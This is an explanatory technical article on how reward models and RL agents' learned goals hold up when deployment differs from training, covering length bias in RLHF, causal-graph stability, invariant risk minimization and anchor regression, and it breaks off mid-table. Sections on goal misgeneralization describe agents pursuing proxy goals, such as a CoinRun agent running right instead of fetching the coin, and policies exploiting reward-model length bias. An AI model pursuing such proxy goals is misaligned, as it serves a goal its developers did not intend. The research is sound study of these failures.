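# How stable learned goals and reward models should be when deployment differs from training

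## What it means for a reward model or a goal to survive a change of setting

A *deployment shift* is a difference between the data distribution a system was trained on and the one it encounters in deployment. Such shifts can make any predictor less accurate, but they have particular consequences for *reward models* and for the goals that agents learn from reward. A reward model learns from human or AI judgments to score outputs, and is then used to train another model or select among its outputs. Both reward models and learned goals can come to depend on features that correlate with what people want in the training data but not in deployment. A designer can remove every such dependence, which makes the system stable but usually less accurate, or keep some, which works as long as the shift is small.

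### A reward model that favors long answers

Suppose a reward model learns from human ratings of written answers, and long answers tend to get higher ratings. This is partly because a longer answer has room for more information, and partly because careful writers write more and raters like the care. The model's only input about an answer is its text, not the writer's effort, so it learns a single weight for length that combines the two effects. The company then introduces a house style that requires some teams to add more background to every answer. Those teams' answers get longer without their writers trying any harder, so the reward model now scores them too high.

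A *mechanism* is the process that generates one variable from its causes. House style and effort together generate length, and the new style changes that mechanism but not raters' tastes. Length is an *unstable feature*, meaning that its statistical link to the target (here the rating) changes when some mechanism changes. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) describes a similar medical case. A model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays also has access to the image's style, meaning its text, orientation and coloring. Each hospital department has its own equipment and protocols, so style indicates the department, which is correlated with who is ill. The association between style and illness fails when a department buys a new machine.

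*Full invariance* means using only associations that stay the same under arbitrarily large changes in the named mechanisms. The mechanisms must be named because nothing can be invariant to every change; if raters' tastes changed too, no feature of the text would be safe to rely on. *Partial stability* means keeping some weight on unstable features, with the amount chosen to suit shifts up to a stated size.

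### From pairwise comparisons to a policy

Most reward models for language models learn from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model's scores (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

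The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r(x,y)$, then the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a one-half probability of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change it. Training adjusts the model to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ on average, where $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. This loss does not distinguish the reason for a preference from a feature that merely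 accompanies it. If raters choose long answers more often, giving points for length lowers the loss, whether or not length is the reason for their choice.

The last step trains a *policy*, the rule by which an agent or language model chooses its actions or responses. Writing $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model at the start of this step, developers maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

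The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to it. The optimized policy's outputs form the *policy-induced distribution*, which may not resemble the answers that raters originally compared.

The length example simplifies a pattern that researchers have seen repeatedly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward scores tracked length closely, and that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF brought over supervised fine-tuning. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 judged variants of its own answers. More detailed answers won more often, but pasting the same answer three times in a row brought its win rate below 50%. That fits the idea that longer answers are preferred mainly because they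 carry more information, at least when the judge is a machine. Human raters may also have a worse reason to prefer them, as Lambert suggests that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly.

The link between an answer's length and its reward can also change sign. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics, using correct solutions of about 171 words on average and wordier versions of about 477. An older model scored the wordy versions higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, scored them lower, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

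A reward model can go wrong even when all the features it relies on matter to the true reward. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, built preference data in which truthfulness and instruction-following both contributed to the true reward, and varied how strongly the two were correlated in training. With a training correlation of 0.9, the reward model picked the preferred answer 67.6% of the time on new examples with the same correlation, and 57.8% of the time when the correlation was negative. The training correlation explains only part of this drop, because accuracy also fell from 69.3% to 64.5% for a model trained on data with no correlation, but the drop was about twice as large with the correlation. The correlated data gave the model too little evidence about how much each feature contributed to the reward, which is also the problem with length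 and effort.

### Goals that come apart from their training

Reinforcement learning agents face a version of the same problem. Training rewards behavior, and more than one goal can produce the rewarded behavior. A *proxy goal* rewards nearly the same behavior as the intended goal in training but different behavior elsewhere. A *distinguishing situation* is one where pursuing the proxy goal leads to different behavior than pursuing the intended goal.

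In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skillfully to the right-hand end and mostly ignored the coin. The goal "move right" had worked as well as "get the coin" in every training level.

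In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. This differs from a loss of competence, in which the agent gets stuck or flails. The distinction affects which remedies help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that giving a planning agent a better model of the world should make it less clumsy, but if the reward it plans with is biased, the better model can also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong thing.

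In Langosco and colleagues' semi-formal definition, an agent's goal has misgeneralized if the agent gets low reward in the new setting and its behavior there is more probable under a mixture of goal-directed policies than under a mixture of policies that optimize nothing in particular. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning and also requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Without this requirement, an agent that had no way to succeed could count as having the wrong goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that "low reward" is still imprecise. One way to measure the failure is *regret*, the gap between the return (total reward) that a policy gets and the best return available in that situation.

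There is some evidence that an agent's behavior outside its training can reflect a goal rather than being erratic. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek colored shapes in mazes and then offered them pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. For about 90% of held-out pairs, giving each object a single score per agent correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. These were small agents in toy mazes, but their training had not required consistent preferences of this kind.

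### Two ways to rank the same predictors

We can use the running example to work out how much weight the reward model should put on length. Consider two answers to the same prompt. Let $e$ be the difference in their writers' effort, with mean zero and variance one, and let $s$ be the extra length that house style gives to the first answer. The difference in length is $l = e + s$. (A style that lengthened both answers equally would cancel out, as a constant does in the Bradley-Terry formula.) Let the rater's strength of preference be $l + e$ plus noise, so the rater gives one point per unit of length itself and one per unit of effort.

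In training $s = 0$, so length and effort coincide and the best weight on length is 2. Half of that weight reflects the benefit of length and the other half borrows from effort. After a shift of size $s$, a model with weight $w$ has an expected squared error, leaving out the noise, of

$$(2-w)^2 + (1-w)^2 s^2.$$

The naive model ($w = 2$) has error $s^2$, which is zero in training and grows without limit as the shift grows. With $w = 1$ the error is 1 whatever the house style does, so the model is fully invariant. Removing length from the model ($w = 0$) gives an error of $4 + s^2$, which is worse than the naive model at every shift. It isn't invariant either, because the added length does change what raters think. Invariance here requires removing only the borrowed half of the weight.

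*Average risk* is the expected loss averaged over possible deployments, each weighted by its probability. *Worst-case risk* is the largest expected loss over a stated set of possible deployment distributions. In the notation of Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, lightly adapted, a predictor $f$ has worst-case risk

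$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) = \sup_{\mathbb{P} \in \mathcal{P}} \mathcal{R}(f; \mathbb{P}),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions that the designer wants to guard against and $\mathcal{R}(f;\mathbb{P})$ is the expected loss under one of them. Suppose that house style stays put in nine deployments out of ten and adds two units of length in the tenth.

| Weight on length | Average risk | Worst case, shifts up to 2 | Worst case, shifts of any size |
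|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (naive fit) | 0.40 | 4.00 | unlimited |
| 1.5 (partial stability) | 0.35 | 1.25 | unlimited |
| 1 (full invariance) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The naive fit performs better than the invariant one on average but worse in the worst case. Neither ranking is wrong, since average and worst-case performance are different measures. Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations and in bicycle-rental records, where the model that used every feature had lower average error in unfamiliar seasons but much more variable error.

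### Full invariance or a cheap proxy

Designers can either demand full invariance and accept the lost accuracy or, when they expect shifts to be small, keep convenient proxies that are sensitive to shifts.

Subbaswamy and colleagues warn about a pneumonia model that illustrates the case for invariance. The model learned from hospital patients that people with asthma were less likely to die, but this was because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. If the hospital had used the model to decide whom to admit, the model would have rated some of the patients who most needed a bed as low-risk. Moving from treating admitted patients to choosing whom to admit is a large change in policy, and slightly reducing the weight on the asthma feature would do little to prevent the error. When designers can't say how large a change might be, invariance's guarantee, which holds for changes of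 any size, justifies giving up a good deal of accuracy.

Unstable features, however, often carry information that is harder to get from anything else in the data. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Bias Substitution* that spurious features in preference learning are partly informative about quality, and that preference data alone can't fully identify which features are causes. A designer who insists on invariance may therefore lose useful information and still not achieve invariance. The method in *Anchor regression* (2018) offers a compromise by moving gradually from an ordinary least-squares fit toward a causal one, much as the weight in the table moves from 2 toward 1.

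The weight of 1.5 looks attractive in the table because of three assumptions: shifts have a known maximum size, run in directions seen in training, and do not depend on the learned model.

*Shift size* is how far the changed variables move. If house style adds six units of length instead of two, the error at weight 1.5 rises from 1.25 to 9.25, while the invariant model's error stays at 1. Before choosing the weight, the designer needs a limit on shift size, which has to come from knowledge of the deployment because the training data can't guarantee it.

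*Shift direction* refers to which variables, or combinations of variables, change. Kostin and colleagues limit size and direction together by requiring that the shift $A$, now a vector with one entry per feature, satisfy $\mathbb{E}[AA^\top] \preceq M$. The matrix $M$ caps the average squared shift along every direction, and a cap of zero allows no shift in that direction. Existing methods often take $M$ to be a multiple of the shifts seen among the training environments. A larger multiple allows bigger shifts of the familiar kinds but no new kinds. If past house styles differed only in length, such a bound does not protect against a style that changes tone.

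The assumption that the shift is independent of the learned model is easier to overlook. In the worst-case formula, the set $\mathcal{P}$ stays the same whichever predictor $f$ the designer picks. This fits a change of house style, which managers choose without consulting the reward model, but it does not obviously fit RLHF, where the policy's outputs depend on the scores whose reliability is in question. Lamparth and colleagues therefore separate the audit distribution, on which developers measure a reward model's biases, from the policy-induced distribution, on which those biases take effect. A reward model that overweights length can push the policy toward longer answers even if the house style stays the same.

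## What full invariance costs in accuracy

In the length example, the fully invariant weight gave an error of 1 under every house style, including the original one, where the naive fit had no error. In general, the loss in accuracy from full invariance depends on how much of the useful information in the data comes through associations that might break, and on how precisely a method can remove those associations without removing others.

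### Reading stability off a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. In the framework of Subbaswamy and colleagues, the designer marks an arrow as an *unstable edge* if its strength or form may differ between environments, which are settings with their own data distributions. If the whole mechanism behind a variable may change, the designer marks every arrow into that variable. In the length example, the arrow from effort to length is unstable, and the arrows from effort and length to the rating are stable.

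Association can flow along a path with or against its arrows. Length is associated with the rating through the direct arrow and through the path from length back to effort and then forward to the rating. A path is *active* if it is open given the model's inputs. Including a common cause among the inputs closes the path through it, while including a common effect can open one. The first theorem is that a prediction is stable if the mechanism generating the target is stable and no active path to the target contains an unstable edge. The printed theorem covers only paths that start at the model's inputs, but the proof needs the wider condition. For example, the reward model without length has no inputs left, but the unstable path through length to the rating stays open.

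The three ways to disable an unstable edge differ in precision. The least precise is conditioning, which here means predicting from a chosen subset of the observed features. In the chest X-ray example, the department is hidden and the style affects the X-ray, so the only stable predictor of this kind uses neither the style nor the X-ray and gives every patient the same probability of pneumonia.

Intervening on style is more precise. The model predicts as if someone had set the style by hand, which removes every causal arrow into style but keeps the arrows from style to other variables. The model can then use the X-ray again, treating style as a known influence on it. In the length example, intervening on length gives exactly the invariant weight of 1.

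An intervention removes every arrow into a feature, which is still too much when only one of several arrows is unstable. Computing a counterfactual removes only the unstable arrow, by replacing the feature with the value it would have had if the unstable cause had stayed at a reference value. In a linear model where $x$ contributes $\lambda x$ to the feature $z$, the model uses $z^* = z - \lambda x$ instead of $z$.

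The more precise methods require the designer to know more about how the data arose. A designer can always fit a model to a subset of features, but hidden common causes can make the interventional predictor impossible to estimate from the training data. The counterfactual predictor also requires assumptions about the form of the mechanisms. A designer who knows little may therefore have to discard stable information along with the unstable.

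### What the deleted edge was worth

For linear models with Gaussian noise, Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that a stable predictor has the same mean squared error in every environment. They define its *regret* in an environment as the gap between its error and that of the best predictor for that environment. The best stable predictor has no regret in an environment where the unstable edges have zero strength. As a single unstable edge gets stronger, the best predictor's error goes to zero, while the stable predictor's error stays the same.

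A small case illustrates all three results. Let $y$ be the quality of an answer, with variance 1, and suppose that better answers cite more sources, so that the number of citations (suitably scaled) is $x = \lambda y + u$, where $u$ is noise with variance 1. The strength $\lambda$ depends on house rules and is unstable. The stable predictor ignores citations and has an error of 1. A predictor that knows $\lambda$ has an error of $1/(1+\lambda^2)$, so the stable predictor's regret is

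$$1 - \frac{1}{1+\lambda^2} = \frac{\lambda^2}{1+\lambda^2}.$$

The regret from full invariance is 0 when $\lambda = 0$, 0.5 when $\lambda = 1$, and 0.96 when $\lambda = 5$, so it is largest when the unstable feature is most informative.

If the designer keeps the citations and trains at $\lambda = 5$, the best weight is $w = 5/26$, or about 0.19, and the error in an environment with strength $\lambda'$ is $(1 - w\lambda')^2 + w^2$. This is below the stable predictor's error of 1 for every $\lambda'$ between about 0.1 and 10.3, so the link can nearly vanish or double before the stable predictor becomes better. If the link reverses to $-5$, the error rises to about 3.9. Subbaswamy and colleagues plotted the same pattern for a slightly larger model, also trained at a strength of 5. The unstable predictor was more accurate throughout an interval around the training value and deteriorated quickly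 outside it.

### Adding unstable features back

Whether that interval is wide enough depends on the environments the designer expects. In a simulation, Subbaswamy and colleagues drew the strength of the unstable edge from normal distributions centered on its training value, with standard deviations from 1 to 4. The unstable predictor had lower average regret than the stable one when the standard deviation was below about 3.1, which was the case for roughly two thirds of the distributions they tried. Its maximum error was worse for every distribution, including the narrowest. If the training value was 5, as in their plotted example, a standard deviation of 3.1 puts about one environment in ten outside the range from zero to twice the training value. Shifts that large therefore had to happen roughly a tenth of the time before they outweighed the everyday benefit of the unstable feature.

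The simulation also tested a stepwise algorithm for putting unstable features back into a stable predictor. The designer states a prior over environments and samples from it. Each sampled environment has a covariance matrix, from which the error of any set of regression weights $\beta$ follows directly:

$$\text{MSE}(\beta) = \sigma_y^2 - 2\beta^\top \Sigma_{xy} + \beta^\top \Sigma_{xx}\,\beta.$$

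Here $\sigma_y^2$ is the target's variance, $\Sigma_{xy}$ contains the covariances between the features and the target, and $\Sigma_{xx}$ contains the features' covariances with each other. The algorithm starts with the stable features, adds whichever unstable feature most lowers the error averaged over the samples, and repeats until no addition lowers it further. Because it optimizes only the average, its predictor had the same poor worst case as the unstable predictor until the standard deviation reached about 3.3. It also either includes a feature in full or leaves it out, whereas a penalty tuned to a maximum shift size would shrink the feature's weight.

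The bicycle-rental test used 17,379 hourly records from two years, with the seasons as environments. Both models predicted the square root of the rental count. The unstable model used temperature, "feels like" temperature, humidity and wind speed, while the stable model used only humidity and wind speed, the subset that a search for invariant features had returned. In the season they were trained on, the median squared error was 37 for the unstable model and 41 for the stable one. In the other seasons, the unstable model had a lower average error (51, compared with 58 for the stable model), but its errors spanned a range of 105, compared with 35 for the stable model.

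The stable model's error was far from constant, even though the search for invariant features used held-out data from all four seasons. According to the appendix, this is probably because the mechanism generating the rentals also changed with the season. In that case, no choice of weather features would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and the model is stable only relative to the alternative.

### Invariant is not the same as safest

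The 2022 journal version by the same three authors, *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, replaces the linear theorems with results about worst-case risk. It allows shifts of any size, on the grounds that failures in safety-critical settings are serious and designers can rarely specify a bound with confidence. For classification with a bounded loss, it shows that training in some hypothetical environment gives the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk. An interventional predictor corresponds to training in an environment where the shifting variable takes all its values equally often, which is usually not the environment that minimizes worst-case risk. A predictor can therefore be invariant without having the lowest worst-case risk.

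The researchers tested this on 278,947 emergency-department visits, predicting which patients would develop sepsis. Whether a doctor orders a lactate test is a clue to sepsis, but ordering policies vary between hospitals, so the researchers reweighted the records to imitate a hundred different policies. All three stable models beat the unprotected model once the link between sepsis and testing became weak or reversed. The counterfactual model, trained against the worst policy the algorithm could find, had nearly constant error and the lowest worst-case error as measured by the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probability). But its worst case was only slightly better than the interventional model's, and the interventional model improved when the link was strong, so the interventional model might do better on average. When the researchers scored the same models by log loss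 instead, the counterfactual model did worse than the interventional one. Even a designer who cares only about the worst case therefore has to choose an error measure before deciding which model is safest.

All of this takes the causal graph as given. Subbaswamy and colleagues call this the framework's main limitation, because adding or reversing a single arrow can turn a stable prediction into an unstable one.

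### Do causal features transfer better in practice?

A designer without a full causal graph might simply rely on the causes of the target and avoid its effects and mere correlates. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this rule on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, using datasets that divided naturally into domains. For each task, they used published research and expert advice to pick a strict set of features that almost certainly influence the target, and a wider set of "arguably causal" ones. In predicting diabetes, for example, they put education and past smoking in the strict set. They treated obesity and diet as only arguably causal, since a diagnosis can also change them, and high blood pressure as an effect.

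Models that used every available feature had the highest accuracy, or tied for it within error bars, in both the original and the new domains in all 16 tasks. They also often lost less accuracy than the causal models when moved to a new domain, with a significantly smaller loss in 7 of the 16 tasks. The strict causal models lost less only in predicting hospital mortality, and they did so by giving the most common answer for everyone. Adding effects of the target to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks where the researchers had identified such effects.

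This result partly reflects how few features the strict sets contained. For hospital mortality they kept 5 of 7,491 features, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the strict models did little more than predict the majority label. The result is a fair measure of how much accuracy is lost when a designer can vouch for only a handful of features, but it is weaker evidence that the discarded features were stable. The wider sets are a better test of that because they often kept most of the features. In 15 of the 16 tasks, they lost about as much accuracy in the move to a new domain as the full set did. On this evidence, leaving out the non-causal features added almost no stability.

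Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory, but they doubt that its assumptions hold in data like these. They also suggest why ordinary training might do well. If domains contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best prediction for each kind is the same in every domain, so a model that learns these predictions in one domain can still use them in another.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked for the explanation in the features. They re-examined Nastl and Hardt's plots of how much each feature's relationship to the target changed between domains, and found that many of the features labeled causal had changed the most. In the income task these included place of birth and race, while many non-causal features had barely changed. They argue that either the labels were wrong or there were unmeasured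 common causes. They also give a synthetic example in which the non-causal features' link to the target reverses at test time, and the causal predictor is more accurate. Because they built in the reversal, the example confirms the theory but doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) develops the explanation based on unmeasured common causes. In one of its simulations, the outcome rises with a feature within every environment, but a hidden variable shifts between environments, so the pooled data slope downward. Ordinary regression learns the wrong direction, and so do several methods designed for new environments. Adding another feature that carries information about the hidden variable helps, whether or not that feature causes the outcome. This would explain why non-causal features were useful in Nastl and Hardt's tasks,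 where they would have stood in for unrecorded causes.

These replies support the theory better than the rule of thumb. Nastl and Hardt chose features much as a careful designer would, and if the resulting features were unstable, then judgments about causes are a poor guide to stability in this kind of data. The more serious objection is to the choice of tests. Salaudeen et al. (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, show that a benchmark can reveal the value of causal methods only if the spurious correlations reverse, or become sufficiently weak, in the new domain. That condition probably fails where accuracy in the old and new domains rises and falls together. The citation example has the same problem, since a test within the range of 0.1 to 10.3 will always favor the unstable model.

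More recent work has not changed the overall picture much. Jalaldoust (2026), in *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, notes that existing methods for new domains still do not consistently beat ordinary training on standard benchmarks. *CAFE* (2026) reports a more favorable result for a system that builds new features from the columns of a table and uses an estimated causal structure as a soft preference. On US census data, the system kept 91.4–95.2% of its original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. A rival system guided by correlations did worse than the raw features in two of those three moves. These results are compatible with Nastl and Hardt's findings, because a soft preference for causal structure still lets a model use non-causal features.

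For reward models, the main gap in this evidence is that the tests compare existing populations, and nobody was optimizing against the predictor's scores. Nastl and Hardt themselves say causal methods may well help in a case like the pneumonia model that misjudged asthma patients.

### When too few features are invariant

Hand-sorting features is not practical for text or images, where the useful features are not columns in a table. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) tries to learn them from data collected in several environments. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input, and a predictor $w$ on top of it, such that the same $w$ is optimal in every training environment:

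$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\tilde w} R^e(\tilde w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. In practice, developers replace the constraint with a penalty on the gradient of each environment's loss with respect to $w$. If the gradient is zero everywhere, no environment would benefit from a small change to $w$. The method needs no causal graph, but for the same reason it gives no list of the mechanisms it protects against, so a developer can't easily tell which new environments are safe.

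The constraint also treats every variation alike. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, analyze a linear model in which the causes of the target are known but their weights may differ between environments. With independent features of unit variance, true weights $w_i^e$ and learned weights $\Phi_i$, the zero-gradient condition works out to

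$$\sum_i \Phi_i\,(w_i^e - \Phi_i) = 0 \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

Suppose one feature has the same true weight in every environment, while a second has weight 0.9 in one environment and 1.1 in another. Subtracting one environment's IRM condition from the other's leaves $0.2\,\Phi_2 = 0$, so IRM must drop the second feature. Dropping it adds 0.81 to the squared error in the first environment and 1.21 in the second, whereas a fixed weight of 1 would add only 0.01 in each. Choraria and colleagues prove more generally that if the training set includes an environment where only the truly invariant feature matters, the IRM solution uses only that feature.

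That strictness is useful against some features. In the main example, the target is $y = x_1 + c\,x_2 + \varepsilon$, where $c$ is $1$ in some environments and $-1$ in others, and a third feature $x_3$ is a noisy copy of $y$. IRM rightly drops $x_3$, whose best weight changes with the noise level, but it also drops $x_2$. Because $x_2$ and $\varepsilon$ have equal variance, dropping $x_2$ doubles the squared error compared with a model given the sign of $c$.

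*Partial invariance* groups similar environments and requires invariance only within each group. If every environment in a group has the same $c$, IRM can keep $x_2$ and still reject $x_3$. The developer can train on one group alone, or fit the model to all the data and apply the invariance penalty only within the group. Both approaches require knowing which group the deployment will resemble. Without outside information, the computation needed to search for the right grouping grows exponentially with the number of environments. Dates can guide the grouping, because environments close in time tend to be alike.

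The researchers used dates to predict the prices of houses built between 1970 and 2010 from data on older ones.

| Method | Houses trained on | Average error | Error in worst decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| Ordinary training | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
| IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| Partial invariance | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |

With the full data, IRM had the highest average error and the highest worst-decade error, which invariance is supposed to reduce. Most of the improvement in average error came from leaving out the oldest houses, since ordinary training on the same reduced data did almost as well as partial invariance. The invariance penalty made more difference in the worst decade, where it reduced the error from 0.963 to 0.873.

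The other experiments gave less clear results. In recognizing technical terms in computer-science papers, the best partially invariant model reached 81.2% accuracy, against 79.5% for IRM and 80.0% for ordinary training, with three random seeds each. On an image task with four levels of difference between training and test pictures, partial invariance raised average accuracy from 67% to about 73%. But at one of the larger differences, a version trained on the smaller group alone scored 49% against IRM's 76%, and results varied widely between seeds. Choraria and colleagues concede that ordinary training would probably beat both forms of invariance in their simplified setting if the model's inputs were all real causes. The argument for invariance depends on the data also containing features like $x_3$.

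Partial invariance can also make errors less equal across environments. *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2021) divided 24 simulated environments into groups of various sizes. When the environments overlapped heavily, smaller groups lowered the average error but made errors less equal across environments. When there was little overlap and the classes were easy to tell apart, grouping could improve both, because no single predictor suited all the environments.

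A designer who can label a few examples from deployment can use them to choose among predictors. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study linear regression with several candidate predictors, each built on a different set of possibly invariant features. If the best candidate's error in deployment is at least $\Delta$ lower than the others', on the order of $\log(\text{number of candidates})/\Delta$ labeled examples are enough to match its performance, given plenty of training data and a limited change in the features' own distribution. With many fewer, no algorithm can do so reliably. Large changes in mechanisms produce large gaps between candidates, so a few labels are most informative after a large shift, when invariance is also most valuable. After a small shift, the gaps may be too small to detect,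 but picking the wrong candidate then adds little error.

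## Choosing a degree of invariance for shifts of known size

A designer with no data from deployment can calculate how much weight to give an unstable feature if the size of the shift is limited. *Anchor regression*, by Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen, Bühlmann and Peters, introduced a method of the same name that does this for linear models. The method has a single setting, $\gamma$, and each value of $\gamma$ gives the best weights for shifts up to a corresponding size.

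### Splitting the error

The method requires an *anchor*, a variable that differs across the training data and that none of the other variables influence. The anchor could be the hospital a record came from or the house style a team followed when writing its answers. It may influence the features, the target and hidden variables such as effort. The designer needs to know its value only during training.

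Suppose a linear model predicts a target $Y$ from features $X$ with weights $b$. Its error on one example, the residual, is $r = Y - X^\top b$. Anchor regression splits this residual into $P_A r$, the best linear prediction of $r$ from the anchor $A$, and the remainder, $r - P_A r$. When the anchor is a group label, $P_A r$ is the group's average residual. If the groups are house styles, a reward model that scores one style too high and another too low has a large $P_A r$, even if its errors cancel overall.

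The weights then minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - P_A r)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r)^2\big].$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ puts a heavier penalty on errors that follow the anchor than on other errors. To compute the weights, the designer multiplies by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ the part of each variable that the anchor explains, then runs ordinary least squares. With group labels as the anchor and $\gamma = 4$, this doubles the distances between group averages, so the model trains on exaggerated differences between groups.

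A theorem links the penalty to worst-case risk. It assumes that the variables, including hidden ones, follow linear equations, and that the anchor adds $KA$ to them, where the matrix $K$ holds its effect on each variable. In deployment, some other shift $v$ takes the place of $KA$ and everything else stays the same. Then for any weights $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - P_A r)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r)^2\big] = \sup_{v \in C_\gamma} \mathbb{E}_v\big[r^2\big], \qquad C_\gamma = \{v : vv^\top \preceq \gamma\, K\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,K^\top\}.$$

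The left side can be estimated from training data alone, even though it equals the worst-case risk over deployments that may never have appeared in that data. If the anchor shifts only one variable, $C_\gamma$ contains every shift whose square is at most $\gamma$ times the mean squared shift in training.

The proof uses the fact that the residual in a linear system is a weighted sum of the noise and the shift. Because the two are uncorrelated, the expected squared residual is the sum of their separate contributions. The noise's contribution is the first term on the left. The most that any shift in $C_\gamma$ can contribute is $\gamma$ times the average contribution of the training shifts, which is the second term.

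### Length and effort again

The main example in *Anchor regression* has one feature:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The anchor $A$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and $H$, $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$ are independent with mean zero and variance 1. Let $X$ be the length of an answer, $H$ the writer's effort, $A$ the house style and $Y$ the rating. This resembles the earlier example, except that effort now adds two points to the rating instead of one, and house style already varies in training. The model has access to length but not effort.

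With weight $b$ on length, the residual is

$$r = (1-b)A + (3-b)H + (1-b)\varepsilon_X + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The first term is the anchor's part. If a deployment replaces $A$ with a shift of size $t$, the expected squared error is

$$(1-b)^2 t^2 + (3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1.$$

Three values of $\gamma$ correspond to familiar methods:

- At $\gamma = 0$, the anchor's part of the residual doesn't count. The model learns only from differences between answers written under the same house style, which gives $b = 2$. This is the best weight if house style has no effect in deployment.
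- At $\gamma = 1$, ordinary least squares gives $b = 5/3$, the best weight for shifts as large as those in training.
- As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the anchor's part has to vanish, which requires $b = 1$. Economists know this limit as instrumental-variables regression, and use it to estimate causal effects. Here it gives the true effect of length on the rating, and the error is 5 whatever the house style does.

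As $\gamma$ grows, the weight approaches the causal effect only because house style affects ratings solely through length. Suppose instead that the anchor changed how hard people worked, so that $A$ entered the equation for $H$. The anchor's part of the residual would then be $(3-b)A$, and a large $\gamma$ would push the weight up toward 3. A weight of 1 would no longer be invariant, since its error would be $5 + 4h^2$ after a shift of $h$ in effort. The designer doesn't have to work out which case applies, because the penalty responds to whatever the anchor changed in training. If there are more anchors than features, full invariance may be impossible, because there may be no weights for which the anchor's part is zero.

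### The best weight for a given shift size

Let $T$ be the largest squared shift the designer expects, and let $d = b - 1$ be the weight that length borrows from effort. The worst-case error is then

$$5 - 4d + (T+2)\,d^2,$$

which is smallest at $d = 2/(T+2)$. The best weight is therefore

$$b = 1 + \frac{2}{T+2},$$

and its worst-case error is $5 - 4/(T+2)$. Since the mean squared shift in training is 1, $T$ is the same as $\gamma$ here.

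A designer who uses this weight may still meet a shift of a different size. At an actual shift $t$, the error is below the invariant model's error of 5 if

$$\frac{4(t^2+2)}{(T+2)^2} < \frac{8}{T+2}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad t^2 < 2T + 2.$$

The squared shift can thus be more than twice what the designer planned for before full invariance would have been the better choice.

| Method | Weight on length | Error at $t=0$ | Error at $t=1$ | Error at $t=10$ | Beats invariance up to |
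|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0$ | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 103 | $t = 1.41$ |
| Least squares ($\gamma = 1$) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 47.7 | $t = 2$ |
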